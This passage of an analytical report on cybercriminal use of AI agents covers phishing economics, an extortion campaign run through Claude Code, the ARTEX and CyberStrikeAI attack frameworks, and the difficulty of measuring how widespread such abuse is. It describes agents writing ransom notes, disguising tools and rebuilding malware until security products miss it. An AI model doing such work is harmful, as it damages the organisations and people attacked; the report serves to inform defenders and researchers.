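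At the highest conversion rate and Russian wages, the expert makes $6.10 an hour and the person running the agent makes $338.60. That is about 55 times as much and is probably where "up to 50 times" comes from. In every other case in the model, the expert loses money, so the two profits can't be compared as a multiple. The gap is also much smaller when measured per email instead of per hour of work: the person running the agent makes $5.64 per email, less than twice the expert's $3.08.

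The table uses Russian wages throughout. Rows marked "published" are the researchers' own results, and the others apply their formula with different assumptions.

| Clicks that lead to payment | Other assumptions | Expert's hourly profit | Hourly profit with an agent |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 7.9% | Published | $6 | $339 |
| 7.9% | The expert writes one email for 24 people | $274 | $339 |
| 7.9% | Collecting from each paying victim takes an hour | $5 | $91 |
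| 2.35% | Published | −$2 | $95 |
| 2.35% | Only 11% of people click | −$5 | $13 |
| 0.6% | Only 11% of people click | −$5 | −$3 |

The experts in the trial wrote one email for their whole group, but the model counts 30 minutes of their work for every recipient. Dividing those 30 minutes among the 24 people removes most of the agent's advantage. One email can serve a whole group only when the targets have something in common, as university students do. A large and varied audience would need many different emails, and the agent would again be far ahead.

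Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the time needed to turn a click into money and so probably overestimated profits. This omission inflates the agent's estimated profits most, because its operator spends so little time on anything else. If collecting the money takes an hour per paying victim, the agent's advantage falls from about 55 times to about 17 times.

The hourly figures also exclude the cost of building the tool, which the researchers put at $16,120. An offender would recover this after 2,859 targets at the highest conversion rate and 54,123 at the lowest. Ready-made agent frameworks have probably since reduced this cost.

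Agents probably make tailored phishing more profitable, because labour was its main expense. But the size of the gain depends mostly on how many clicks lead to a payment, which none of these trials measured.

### Filters, logins and cheap labour

Outside a trial, phishing emails have to get past filters. Microsoft flagged 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flagged 8.3B Phishing Emails in Q1 as QR Codes, CAPTCHAs Rise*. Agents can write a different email for every person, which makes filters that look for known wording less effective. They do less to disguise where an email comes from. In the trial by Heiding and colleagues, participants who were suspicious of an email most often cited the sender.

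Models can also help detect phishing. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97 per cent of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 15 per cent, which would make a mail filter unusable. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them.

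Phishers also depend on infrastructure that others can take down. Tycoon2FA was a subscription service that sent tens of millions of phishing emails and could get round ordinary two-step logins. Microsoft, Europol and others disrupted it in March 2026. Activity fell by only 15 per cent that month, but Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) reports that phishing linked to the platform later fell to 92 per cent below its earlier average. Some of its customers may have moved elsewhere, since TechRepublic reports that similar tactics are spreading to other phishing kits. Groups that automate their set-up work, as GTG-20006 did, could also recover faster from a takedown.

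Phishing-resistant login, which Microsoft calls the "gold standard" of security, can protect an account even when a phishing email fools its owner. A passkey, for example, works only on the website it belongs to, so a victim cannot give it to an imitation site. Passkeys do not stop device code phishing, in which the victim logs in to the real site. Attackers have taken up this technique quickly. Of the cases Microsoft saw in the year before its report, 93 per cent came in the second half. Passkeys also do not protect someone whom a scammer has persuaded to send money.

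Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main barrier to automating long scams, because trafficked workers still cost less than access to a model. Agents were not clearly cheaper for short phone scams either. The 2024 estimate put the cost of an automated call at $0.39, which would have paid for about four minutes of work at the Russian wage.

That comparison has probably changed since the interviews, which ended in 2025. The dating-app studio got access to Claude through resellers, which often charge a fraction of the official price. Gressel and colleagues also expect police raids to push syndicates towards software, which does not need a guarded building full of workers.

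They still expect people to handle the last step, taking the victim's money. If agents replaced everyone in the Myanmar division who finds victims and keeps them talking, about 40 of its 300 staff would remain, and not all of them would handle that step. The syndicate could then start far more conversations than its remaining staff could finish.

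## Intrusion and extortion run through agents

In the summer of 2025, one cybercriminal used a hosted coding agent, Claude Code, to do most of the work of an extortion team. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), which calls the operator GTG-2002, the campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

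### One extortionist and 17 organisations

The operator gave the agent a file of instructions, which it used in every session. The file contained a cover story, preferred methods and rules for prioritising targets. The table shows how the operator and the agent divided the work. Its middle column relies partly on simulated instructions that Anthropic published in place of the originals.

| Stage | What the person decided or supplied | What the agent did |
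|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Methods to use and priorities among targets | Scanned thousands of remote-access systems and sorted the results by country and technology |
| Entering and spreading | Access details, and the goal of full control | Identified the most important servers, collected passwords and advised the operator during break-ins |
| Avoiding detection | A request for disguised tools | Wrote them, and suggested other disguises when the first ones failed |
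| Stealing data | The kinds of records to look for | Extracted and sorted identity numbers, bank details, patient records and defence documents |
| Extortion | The choice to threaten publication instead of locking files | Analysed victims' finances, worked out how much to demand and wrote the ransom notes |

The notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, though Anthropic says elsewhere in its report that some demands were higher. They included the victim's financial figures, references to regulations that applied to its industry and a deadline of 48 to 72 hours. The agent also wrote "profit plans" that compared ways to make money from the theft, such as extorting the organisation, selling its data or blackmailing people named in it.

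Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid. If one of the 17 organisations had paid the lowest demand, the operator would have earned an average of about $4,400 per organisation attacked, and would not have had to split it with a team.

According to Anthropic, Claude made strategic as well as tactical decisions. It helped decide which data to take and how much money to demand, but the operator set the goal and could change direction. In one of the simulated summaries, the operator abandons several companies to focus on a government financial institution.

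### An espionage method spreads

In November 2025, Anthropic described GTG-1002, a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign in which agents ran much of the attack. According to Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent*, the agents followed a script as they mapped targets' internet-facing systems, exploited flaws, moved from machine to machine and analysed what they found for its intelligence value. An attacker with such a script has done much of the planning in advance and can reuse the script on the next target.

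By September 2026, Anthropic had found this operating model among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Several groups could have arrived at it independently, without copying GTG-1002, because ordinary coding agents already split up tasks and carry them out in a loop.

Anthropic also found that several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step. Autonomy lets an attacker do more at once, but it does not determine how much damage each attack does.

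### The ShinyHunters affiliates

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, whom Anthropic groups as GTG-50014, mostly started with stolen or exposed logins. One French-speaking operator used ten rented cloud servers to download 1.8 million Android apps, take them apart and search the code for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. The system forwarded working logins to a Telegram group as it found them. A second system collected access tokens for GitHub, a site where companies store their code. Most of this operator's confirmed breaches began with credentials from these two systems.

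The operator searched the apps with an existing program that scans files for secrets, a task that does not require a language model. Agents were more useful afterwards, because a key from an app could open almost any kind of system, and someone has to work out what the system does, what the key allows and where the valuable data are. In one case, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours.

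The affiliates also attacked companies that held other companies' data. One affiliate broke into an online software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. Agents did nearly all of this work. An attack on another software vendor reached thousands of its customers. Claude helped that attacker understand the vendor's programming interfaces and build tools to export data in bulk.

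Attacking a supplier partly avoids the cash-out limit. An offender who breaks into 200 companies separately has to negotiate with each, but one who takes the same data from their supplier can demand a single large payment. The affiliates often threatened to leak the customers' data along with the supplier's own. In the earlier formula, v rises while the number of payments to collect stays the same.

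The operators themselves pressured the victims. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted the data on a public website to make the company pay. They also told an energy company that they could control the current in electric-car chargers at its customers' homes. Anthropic reports this claim but does not confirm it.

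### A lone hacktivist

GTG-50029, the lone French-speaking political hacker who operated for a month using stolen keys, targeted European political parties, media, think tanks and their software suppliers in the spring of 2026. The hacker got inside at least 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked.

The actor chose the targets and built a framework in which agents examined websites before and after logging in, reviewed code and checked findings from different AI models. Claude also helped the actor write an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program that runs many websites, and then test it on a laboratory copy and correct it, all in one session. The exploit created an administrator account without a valid login and worked on at least four victims' sites.

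At a company that runs software for political campaigns, agents repeatedly queried an exposed search function until they had taken about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions. The actor infected another victim's backups so that restoring them would let the actor back in. At a media outlet, the actor planted code that profiled thousands of readers' browsers and used it to hunt for editorial staff's logins.

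In total, the actor took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and records about party donors, members and students, some of them children. The cash-out limit does not protect victims like these, because someone who wants to expose political opponents only has to publish the data.

Anthropic presents the case as evidence that AI can turn low-level hacktivists into advanced attackers. The case is good evidence that one person can do the work of a team, but weaker evidence that AI makes attackers more skilled, because Anthropic does not establish what this person could already do without it. Someone who builds a custom scanner and manages a set of agents may not have been a beginner.

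### Public attack frameworks

Other attackers can now download most of this software. Public offensive frameworks, which their developers usually intend for authorised security tests, give a group of agents standard security tools. Both the hacktivist and the extortionist who attacked AI companies (GTG-50020) used public frameworks such as PentAGI.

ARTEX was the framework that worried governments most in late 2026. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), attackers have used it since at least August, and some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. ARTEX has no model of its own, although American agencies describe its agents as "super intelligence". It connects to ordinary language models, including Claude, GPT and several Chinese ones. DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on the attackers'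 installations that investigators examined. These models are capable and fairly cheap, and they showed no safeguards against this kind of work.

The FBI's cases include thefts from South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. In another case, attackers compromised customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup and gained access to more than 2,250 organisations further down the supply chain. The FBI says ARTEX is particularly good at finding systems that companies protect less well than their main products, such as supplier portals and old services.

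Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026) reports that the developer, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer, denied responsibility for crimes committed with ARTEX and withdrew the code. ARTEX kept spreading because other people had already copied it and a paid version existed. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after the developer withdrew the code in October, though some belonged to researchers and authorised testers.

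Much of the detail about how people use ARTEX comes from reporting on an espionage group. In *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*, Zorz (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike saw a China-linked group use one ARTEX installation against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. A main agent gave work to planner and worker agents, which stored their findings in a shared record. The operator gave written instructions at decision points.

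In one intrusion, the planning agents processed about 1.4 billion tokens of input. That would cost $140 at an illustrative price of ten cents per million tokens, or $4,200 at $3 per million. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group had been active inside nine of the organisations. If all 200 attempts used 1.4 billion tokens each, each of those nine break-ins would have cost about $3,100 with the cheaper model and $93,000 with the more expensive one. The real averages were probably much lower, because agents likely gave up on most targets sooner. Still, the calculation helps explain why cheap models are popular, since a criminal whose victims pay a few thousand dollars could not afford the higher price, though a spy agency might.

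CyberStrikeAI, another public framework, sends the model's commands from a server that the attacker controls to a simple program on the victim's machine, which carries them out. The infected machine never contacts an AI service, so a defender who looked for such connections would find none. Zorz reports that, according to the security company Kaspersky, Chinese-speaking operators used the framework in a campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America.

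An attacker can also build a framework from ordinary products. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an apparently financially motivated attacker who broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then used a coding chatbot and written instructions to set up a group of agents. The agents collected thousands of logins in under six hours and solved technical problems without the operator's help.

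When Google published that case in September, it said the more advanced attackers were beginning to move from simple prompts to agents. By the end of October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) was offering organisations guidance on highly automated intrusions with ARTEX and similar frameworks. In November, Markovic's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reported that Google had found a framework exploiting flaws without human input. Software makers had already issued fixes for those flaws, so the victims were organisations that had not installed them.

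The best-known incident, a campaign against the European Commission's systems, is also one of the least clear. The Commission detected the campaign on 22 October 2026, and its spokesperson called it "AI-generated". Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026) reports that this was the first time the European Union had disclosed an attack using an AI tool. The Commission did not name the tool, but *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) cites a POLITICO report that the EU's cybersecurity team had identified it as ARTEX.

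The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than ten days. The Commission took several applications offline as a precaution, according to Cameron (2026), in *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack*, so the response may have caused some of the disruption. Investigators had found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data and knew of no ransom demand. The incident shows that an automated attack can disrupt a victim's operations even when the attacker may have gained little.

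### Britain's assessment

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) links the marked rise in attacks since September to these frameworks. It finds that attackers who use them work faster, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failures and can run many attacks cheaply. But it also says that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (quoted by Martin) and that the activity is noisy enough to detect easily. Faisal's *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (2026) reports that some attacks caused downtime, while others gave attackers a foothold for later use.

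The timing of the rise fits the release of ARTEX in July and its first known criminal use in August. The cases from Anthropic, Google and the FBI support the agency's view that attacks are faster and cheaper. Its American counterpart, CISA, has responded to many incidents at federal agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) likewise states that the frameworks increase the speed and scale of attacks without changing the techniques attackers use or the vulnerabilities they exploit.

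Not every attacker relied on old weaknesses. The hacktivist exploited a new WordPress flaw, although it affected only a few known victims. GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking espionage group, ran agents that took apart the software of network equipment, looked for flaws and tested exploits on laboratory copies. One of these workflows found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. Most criminals have little reason to search for new flaws while so many organisations leave old ones unpatched.

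The NCSC's finding therefore describes what attackers currently choose to exploit, not everything models can find. On 1 December, a week after its assessment, the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) notes that the institute had not planted a flaw for the models to find.

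Detecting an agent's activity may not be enough to stop an attack. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) lists signs of an agent at work: very fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests and use of newly discovered passwords. ARTEX traffic sometimes includes the word "artex". But the FBI also warns that an attack may be over before defenders can organise a response.

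Agents can be quieter when they have a valid login. Control Risks' *The agentic shift* describes attackers who used Claude Code through legitimate interfaces with standard tools, so much of the traffic looked like routine administration. Many of the ShinyHunters affiliates' intrusions also began with working logins. The NCSC's judgement probably applies best to agents that probe a company's systems from outside, which involves many failed attempts.

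Attacks may also become less noisy as attackers automate ways to avoid detection. GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group that automated its phishing, had agents check whether security products recognised its malware. If any did, the agents rebuilt the malware until they no longer did. Anthropic says this loop could, in theory, work faster than defenders can write new detection rules. Defenders can instead look for suspicious behaviour, such as a new account exporting a whole database, which is harder to disguise than a file.

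### Where agents fail

Most targets in the 11-day ARTEX campaign seem to have avoided a serious break-in. CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside fewer than one in twenty of them, though it may have missed some. The hacktivist got into a third of the tracked targets, but had far fewer targets and more time for each.

Ordinary defences can stop an agent even after it has entered a network. According to the FBI, ARTEX agents tried several ways to reach the servers that control a company's accounts, but security software on the machines blocked them. Agents also searched for Windows computers that lacked one such product, so a company that protects most of its computers may still be vulnerable through the few it missed.

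Agents also depend on people for information they cannot find themselves. In the attack on a Greek government body, the agent did much of the technical work, but the ARTEX operator supplied a file from 2022 containing authentication keys that the organisation had probably never changed. The agent used them to read mailboxes, where it found settings for connecting to the internal network. To use those settings, it needed another key, which the operator supplied and said came from a 2024 leak.

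An attack can be slow even when the agent is fast. In the CyberStrikeAI campaign, people broke in by hand, explored for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. Once they installed the agent, it secured its access and examined the machine within two minutes, then spent about five hours mapping the network. Days later, it took less than an hour to spread to other machines, collect passwords and export a database. The agent's recorded work totaled about six hours, but gaining control of the administrators' accounts took three to four days. The attackers mostly restarted their servers during business hours, which suggests that their working day partly determined the speed of the attack.

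None of these cases shows an agent getting a victim to pay without human involvement. Agents can calculate a ransom and write a persuasive demand, but Anthropic reports the sums extortionists asked for, not what they received.

Agents can also expose the people who use them. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the ARTEX agents' work, including the operator's instructions in Chinese. The ShinyHunters affiliate who searched 1.8 million apps for carelessly stored keys had also left several of their own keys exposed, though that mistake had nothing to do with the agents.

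## How much of this is happening: what abuse reports and independent counts show

The operations described so far show what offenders can do with agents, but not how many offenders do it. Nobody can count them all, because each kind of source covers only part of the activity.

| Source | What it can observe | What it mostly misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model providers | Instructions, replies and tool results on their own models | Other companies' models, privately run open-weight models, and whether victims paid |
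| Security firms | Customers' networks, and tools that attackers leave behind | Organisations that are not customers, and AI use that leaves no trace |
| Governments | Incidents that victims report or agencies investigate | Unreported incidents |
| Public incident lists | Published reports | Attacks that nobody wrote up |
| Forum studies | What offenders tell one another in the open | Private groups, and people who keep quiet |

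### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

Most provider reports consist of case studies, but Anthropic published a larger analysis in June 2026. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample leaves out banned accounts that the researchers knew too little about to classify. They summarised what each account had done and matched the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, which gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

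They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding ratings for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so an attacker with no known victim would score zero. Adding them gives that attacker a score above zero, which is useful to a company deciding whom to investigate. But an account can score high without harming anyone, so the scores are a poor measure of damage.

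The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from about 33.5 per cent in the first six months to 56.1 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, though they acknowledge better detection may explain part of the rise.

The number of riskier accounts for each low-risk one rose from about 0.5 to about 1.3. If attackers' behaviour had not changed, Anthropic's chance of catching and documenting a riskier account, relative to a low-risk one, would have had to increase 2.5-fold. That would be a big change for one year, so at least some of the rise is probably real. But it doesn't show that there are more attackers, because the share of riskier accounts can rise while the total stays the same.

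Eighty per cent of the accounts misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but most used the model for preparation rather than to run intrusions. Sixty-seven per cent developed malware with it, while only 54 accounts, or 6.5 per cent, used it for lateral movement, which means going from one machine to another inside a victim's network. The selection may also have inflated the figure for Claude Code, because investigators needed detailed evidence to include an account, and an agent's many tool calls provide it.

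The 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, and Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker. But this link is probably partly built into the score, because a model that helps inside a victim's network contributes more to an attack and can do more harm.

Work inside victims' networks became more common. Between the two halves of the year, observations of attackers looking up accounts on a victim's systems rose by 8.9 per cent and those of automated data theft by 6.2 per cent, while those of tool development fell by 12 per cent. These changes are small compared with the jump in risk ratings, and the typical account used 16 techniques in both halves.

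AI directly executed or orchestrated a majority of the operations described in Anthropic's September 2026 report, according to a Reuters story carried by 93.5 The Lloyd. But the report covers Anthropic's most notable cases, some of them more recent than the 832 accounts, so those accounts are a better guide to what ordinary offenders were doing, at least until March.

### What OpenAI and Google found

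OpenAI has repeatedly described a smaller change. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster and do not gain new offensive abilities from OpenAI's models. By the time of that report, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, including propaganda and scam networks as well as hackers.

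OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that offenders typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and may use different models for different steps. A provider may therefore see only one step of a crime, and adding up several providers' figures could count the same group more than once.

OpenAI's finding doesn't rule out a large increase in attacks, since the British and American cyber agencies found that agents can use old methods faster and against more targets.

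In November 2026, Google's analysts reported what they believe is the first attack that AI ran from start to finish, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). The system, which they call "exploit_agent", compares the code of widely used software before and after a security update to work out which flaw the update fixes. It then writes an exploit and launches it.

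The analysts attributed the system to Russian speakers because of comments in its code. Victims' data on one of the attackers' servers suggested that they had targeted French media, entertainment and education websites. The case is good evidence that criminals or spies have automated the whole process at least once, but it is little evidence of how often they do so.

Google also reports that hundreds of supposed exploits for the two flaws appeared online within days of updates to PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. Counting published exploits would therefore have greatly overestimated the danger.

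The other figure counts zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about them. Google counted 22 in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. This is a better measure because it counts flaws that attackers used, but it covers a single month and does not show that AI found the flaws.

### Public lists of incidents

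Security writer Daniel Miessler built hackingincidents.ai to find out how much attackers use AI. The site, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), lists 289 operations up to 17 November 2026 in which attackers used AI or were credibly suspected of using it, according to published reports. AI ran 25 of them on its own and 67 semi-autonomously, and it assisted a person in the other 197.

| Year | Incidents | Incidents that AI ran alone or semi-autonomously |
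|---|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

The share of incidents in which AI did the attack work itself rose from 16 per cent in 2025 to 45 per cent in 2026. This fits other evidence that agents are doing more. But the site warns that it counts published reports, so it misses incidents that nobody noticed or wrote up. An attack run by an agent is more newsworthy than one in which someone used a chatbot to fix a script, so agent-run attacks are probably overrepresented in the count.

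The list is also not fully independent of the model providers. It grades 146 of its 289 incidents as confirmed, but a provider's statement, backed by its own records, is enough for that grade. Only 57 of the incidents were reported by two or more independent publishers.

Incidents also differ greatly in size. The list has one entry for an attempt to imitate the voice of Ferrari's chief executive and one for the whole Storm-2139 network, which resold stolen access to AI services. It also includes state espionage and deepfake fraud, so 289 is not a count of crimes committed with hosted agents.

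Even the number of fully autonomous attacks depends on the definition. Google announced what it believed was the first one on 16 November, a day before the list's count reached 25. Google counted an attack as fully autonomous only if no human took part at any stage of the intrusion, and many of the 25 presumably wouldn't meet that standard.

*Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) also describes a companion index of 154 open-source attack frameworks. Published reports show attackers using 14 of them and link seven to confirmed breaches. Most of the frameworks therefore have no known criminal use, and counting them is a poor way to estimate the number of attacks. But a single popular framework such as ARTEX can serve many attackers.

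Other lists have similar problems. The OECD's monitor uses AI to classify news stories. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) treats a reported theft as actual harm, although the authorities denied the theft. MIT warns that its incident tracker relies on voluntary reports and machine classification, and that its trends are only indicative.

Victims often cannot tell whether AI was used in an attack, because they see the attacker's code and commands, which may look much the same whether a person or a model produced them. The AI Incident Database describes a case in which many malicious packages appeared on RubyGems, a site where programmers share code. Researchers linked the packages to OpenAI's agents. RubyGems removed more than 500 of the packages but could not confirm that AI had written them.

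### Counting talk on criminal forums

The security firm Flashpoint tracks what criminals say on forums and chat services. It recorded about 362,000 discussions of AI in November 2025 and roughly 6 million in December, according to Help Net Security's *Agentic attack chains advance as infostealers flood criminal markets*.

Flashpoint's count of ransomware attacks rose by 53 per cent over the whole of 2025, to 8,835, a much slower increase than sixteenfold in a month. Ian Gray, a vice president at the firm, called the surge in discussion a meaningful signal but said widespread use in operations had not yet arrived. Many criminals were still struggling to join separate tools into a reliable process.

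The figures are also hard to reconcile. Flashpoint reports more than 1.5 billion AI discussions, apparently for 2025, yet says activity peaked at about 6 million in December. Twelve months at that level would total only 72 million. The two figures must be for different things or different periods.

Counting the discussions gives a very different impression from reading them. Hughes and colleagues searched their collection of underground forums for words such as "GPT", "prompt" and "model", and found 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and December 2025. They then used a language model to find threads about vibe coding or hacking, in which a user describes what they want and AI writes the code. The model classified 97.3 per cent of the threads as "other". The researchers read the remaining 2,603 and found about a fifth irrelevant.

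That filter was too narrow to find every use of AI, so the researchers also read random samples, for a total of about 3,200 threads. They found AI mainly in businesses that were already highly automated, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams. They found almost no discussion of using agents to set up servers, manage botnets or cash out.

Hughes and colleagues consider this silence informative because people on these forums usually start selling tools and guides for a new criminal technique when it works, and the researchers found no such market for agents. They later extended the data to 10 July 2026. From January, forum users took up Claude for coding in large numbers, much as ordinary programmers did, but mostly for generic programming. Some discussed agents, largely for tedious maintenance and running bots. Many announced that they had finished a project with AI,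 then complained that they could not make money from it.

The researchers' advice to governments and industry is "don't panic". They conclude that as of mid-2026 there was no empirical evidence that AI had greatly disrupted the hacking side of cybercrime.

### The case against provider reports, and the replies

Hughes and colleagues also criticise the reports that AI companies and security firms publish, because these organisations generally do not release the data that would let others check their claims, and they have an incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. As an example of that incentive, Google published its November findings on the same day as *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which used the shift to autonomous attacks to promote a defence product built on Google's own Gemini model.

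The criticism applies to Anthropic's account of GTG-1002, the 2025 espionage campaign. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* says the attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations and that Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. But the figure that spread was that AI had automated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) repeats it from a newspaper article. That figure describes how the attackers divided the work between themselves and AI, and doesn't measure how well the attack succeeded.

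When several sources repeat one company's claim, it can look like several independent findings. In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that AI was magnifying the reach and impact of traditional attacks. But EconoTimes' *GAO Says AI Expands Cyberattack Reach While Aiding U.S. Defenders* notes that one of the GAO's main examples came from industry reporting. The FBI, CISA and Britain's NCSC are stronger sources on this point because they have investigated or responded to attacks themselves.

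Providers have some good reasons to withhold data. Transcripts of an attack contain victims' passwords and files, and could teach other people how to repeat it. But providers could still let outside researchers examine the records under a confidentiality agreement, which is how the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre shares its forum collection with academics.

It has also become harder for sceptics to doubt that agents really carry out attacks. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts from ARTEX attackers, and Sophos reconstructed what the Aur0ra group did with Cursor. Neither finding depends on a model provider's account of its own customers. Both firms sell security, but they worked from traces the attacks left behind.

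Forum studies can miss such a change. Hughes and colleagues looked at forums that anyone can join, and they acknowledge that closed groups may behave differently or that people may have moved to services such as Telegram. Someone with a profitable method also has little reason to advertise it. Attackers could download ARTEX for free, so they did not need a forum market to get it.

The extended forum data also end in July 2026, the month ARTEX came out. The study is good evidence that agents had not transformed everyday cybercrime by that summer, but it cannot rule out a change in the autumn.

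Providers may also be seeing less of the problem. Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, predicted that such reports would reveal attackers' activity only for a short time, because attackers would be running models on their own machines within a year. This has partly come true. Google's exploit_agent combines leading commercial models with locally hosted ones, although Anthropic was still finding plenty of abuse on its own service in August 2026. If more attackers switch to local models, a provider could ban fewer accounts even as the number of attacks rises.

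### What would settle the scale

The most basic missing figures are the totals needed to turn counts into rates. Anthropic could report how many accounts it bans for cyber abuse each quarter and apply the same risk criteria to a random sample of them. Readers could then tell whether the riskier group was growing in number as well as in share, although changes in detection would still affect the result.

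Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026) reports that the campaign targeted more than 1,200 websites, which suggests a success rate of about 8 per cent. It says some of the successful intrusions cost roughly $50. In other campaigns, the confirmed success rate ranged from under 5 per cent for one ARTEX installation to a third for the lone hacktivist. Nobody has published a comparable rate for people attacking similar targets by hand, so it is unclear whether agents have a higher success rate or simply make more attempts.

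Companies that investigate break-ins could estimate how many involve agents by checking every case for them, instead of writing up only the striking ones. They would also need to record when they could not tell. Suppose they examined 1,000 intrusions, found clear signs of an agent in 150, ruled one out in 350 and could not decide about the other 500. The true share would be between 15 and 65 per cent. Even that wide a range would be more useful than a list of incidents, and better evidence from providers could narrow it.

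Victims' losses need measuring too. Anthropic's reports leave out ransom payments, and victims who complain to the FBI mention AI only if they noticed or suspected it. A useful study would follow the same kinds of victim over time and record what they paid, what the recovery cost and whether the attackers had used an agent.

In 2025, ransomware attacks rose by 53 per cent, but hackingincidents.ai recorded only 13 operations of any kind that AI ran alone or semi-autonomously. Ransomware can evidently grow quickly with little sign of agents, so a similar rise in 2026 would not show that agents were responsible. The evidence would be stronger if attacks grew fastest among small organisations with old, unpatched software, and if investigators found agents in a large share of those cases.

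## What bulletproof hosting and cloud abuse teach

Criminals rented servers long before they rented agents. Police have seized some of the sellers' records, and researchers have measured how quickly the trade recovered after takedowns, so the evidence about servers is much better than the evidence about agents. It gives some idea of what to expect when companies or governments try to cut off criminals' access to AI.

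Bulletproof hosts rent servers to offenders and knowingly ignore or obstruct abuse complaints and takedown requests. Offenders use the servers for things that have to stay online, such as phishing pages and botnet control centres.

### Hiding among honest customers

The first bulletproof hosts ran their own networks. These were easy to find because a network full of criminals attracts far more complaints than others do, and defenders could block all of its addresses at once. Many hosts therefore began renting servers from ordinary companies and subletting them. This scattered the criminal servers among those of honest customers, so no single network stood out. *Under the Shadow of Sunshine* (Alrwais, Liao and colleagues, 2017) was the first systematic study of this arrangement.

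Researchers responded by looking for abuse in the smaller blocks of addresses that a company assigns to a reseller. This works only if the reseller has a formal agreement with the company and the company records it in the public register of internet addresses.

MaxiDed, a large bulletproof host that Dutch and Thai police shut down in May 2018, mostly avoided such agreements. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) analysed seven years of its records and found that MaxiDed was a marketplace. Fourteen outside merchants listed servers belonging to legitimate hosting companies and stated which kinds of abuse were allowed on each server. MaxiDed took 20 per cent of each sale. A merchant could wait until a customer had paid before renting the server.

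MaxiDed's servers came from 394 companies. Noroozian and colleagues sampled servers from 22 of the reputable ones. The register linked only 24 per cent of the sampled servers to any reseller, and none to MaxiDed.

### Cheap servers and small profits

The bulletproof host MaxiDed charged only 40 to 54 per cent extra for permission to abuse a server, despite bulletproof hosting's reputation for being expensive. The median price of a dedicated machine was $146 a month with permission and $95 without. Only the riskiest packages cost much more. Packages that let customers fake the source of their traffic, which is useful for flooding attacks, cost about 3.5 times as much as ordinary ones.

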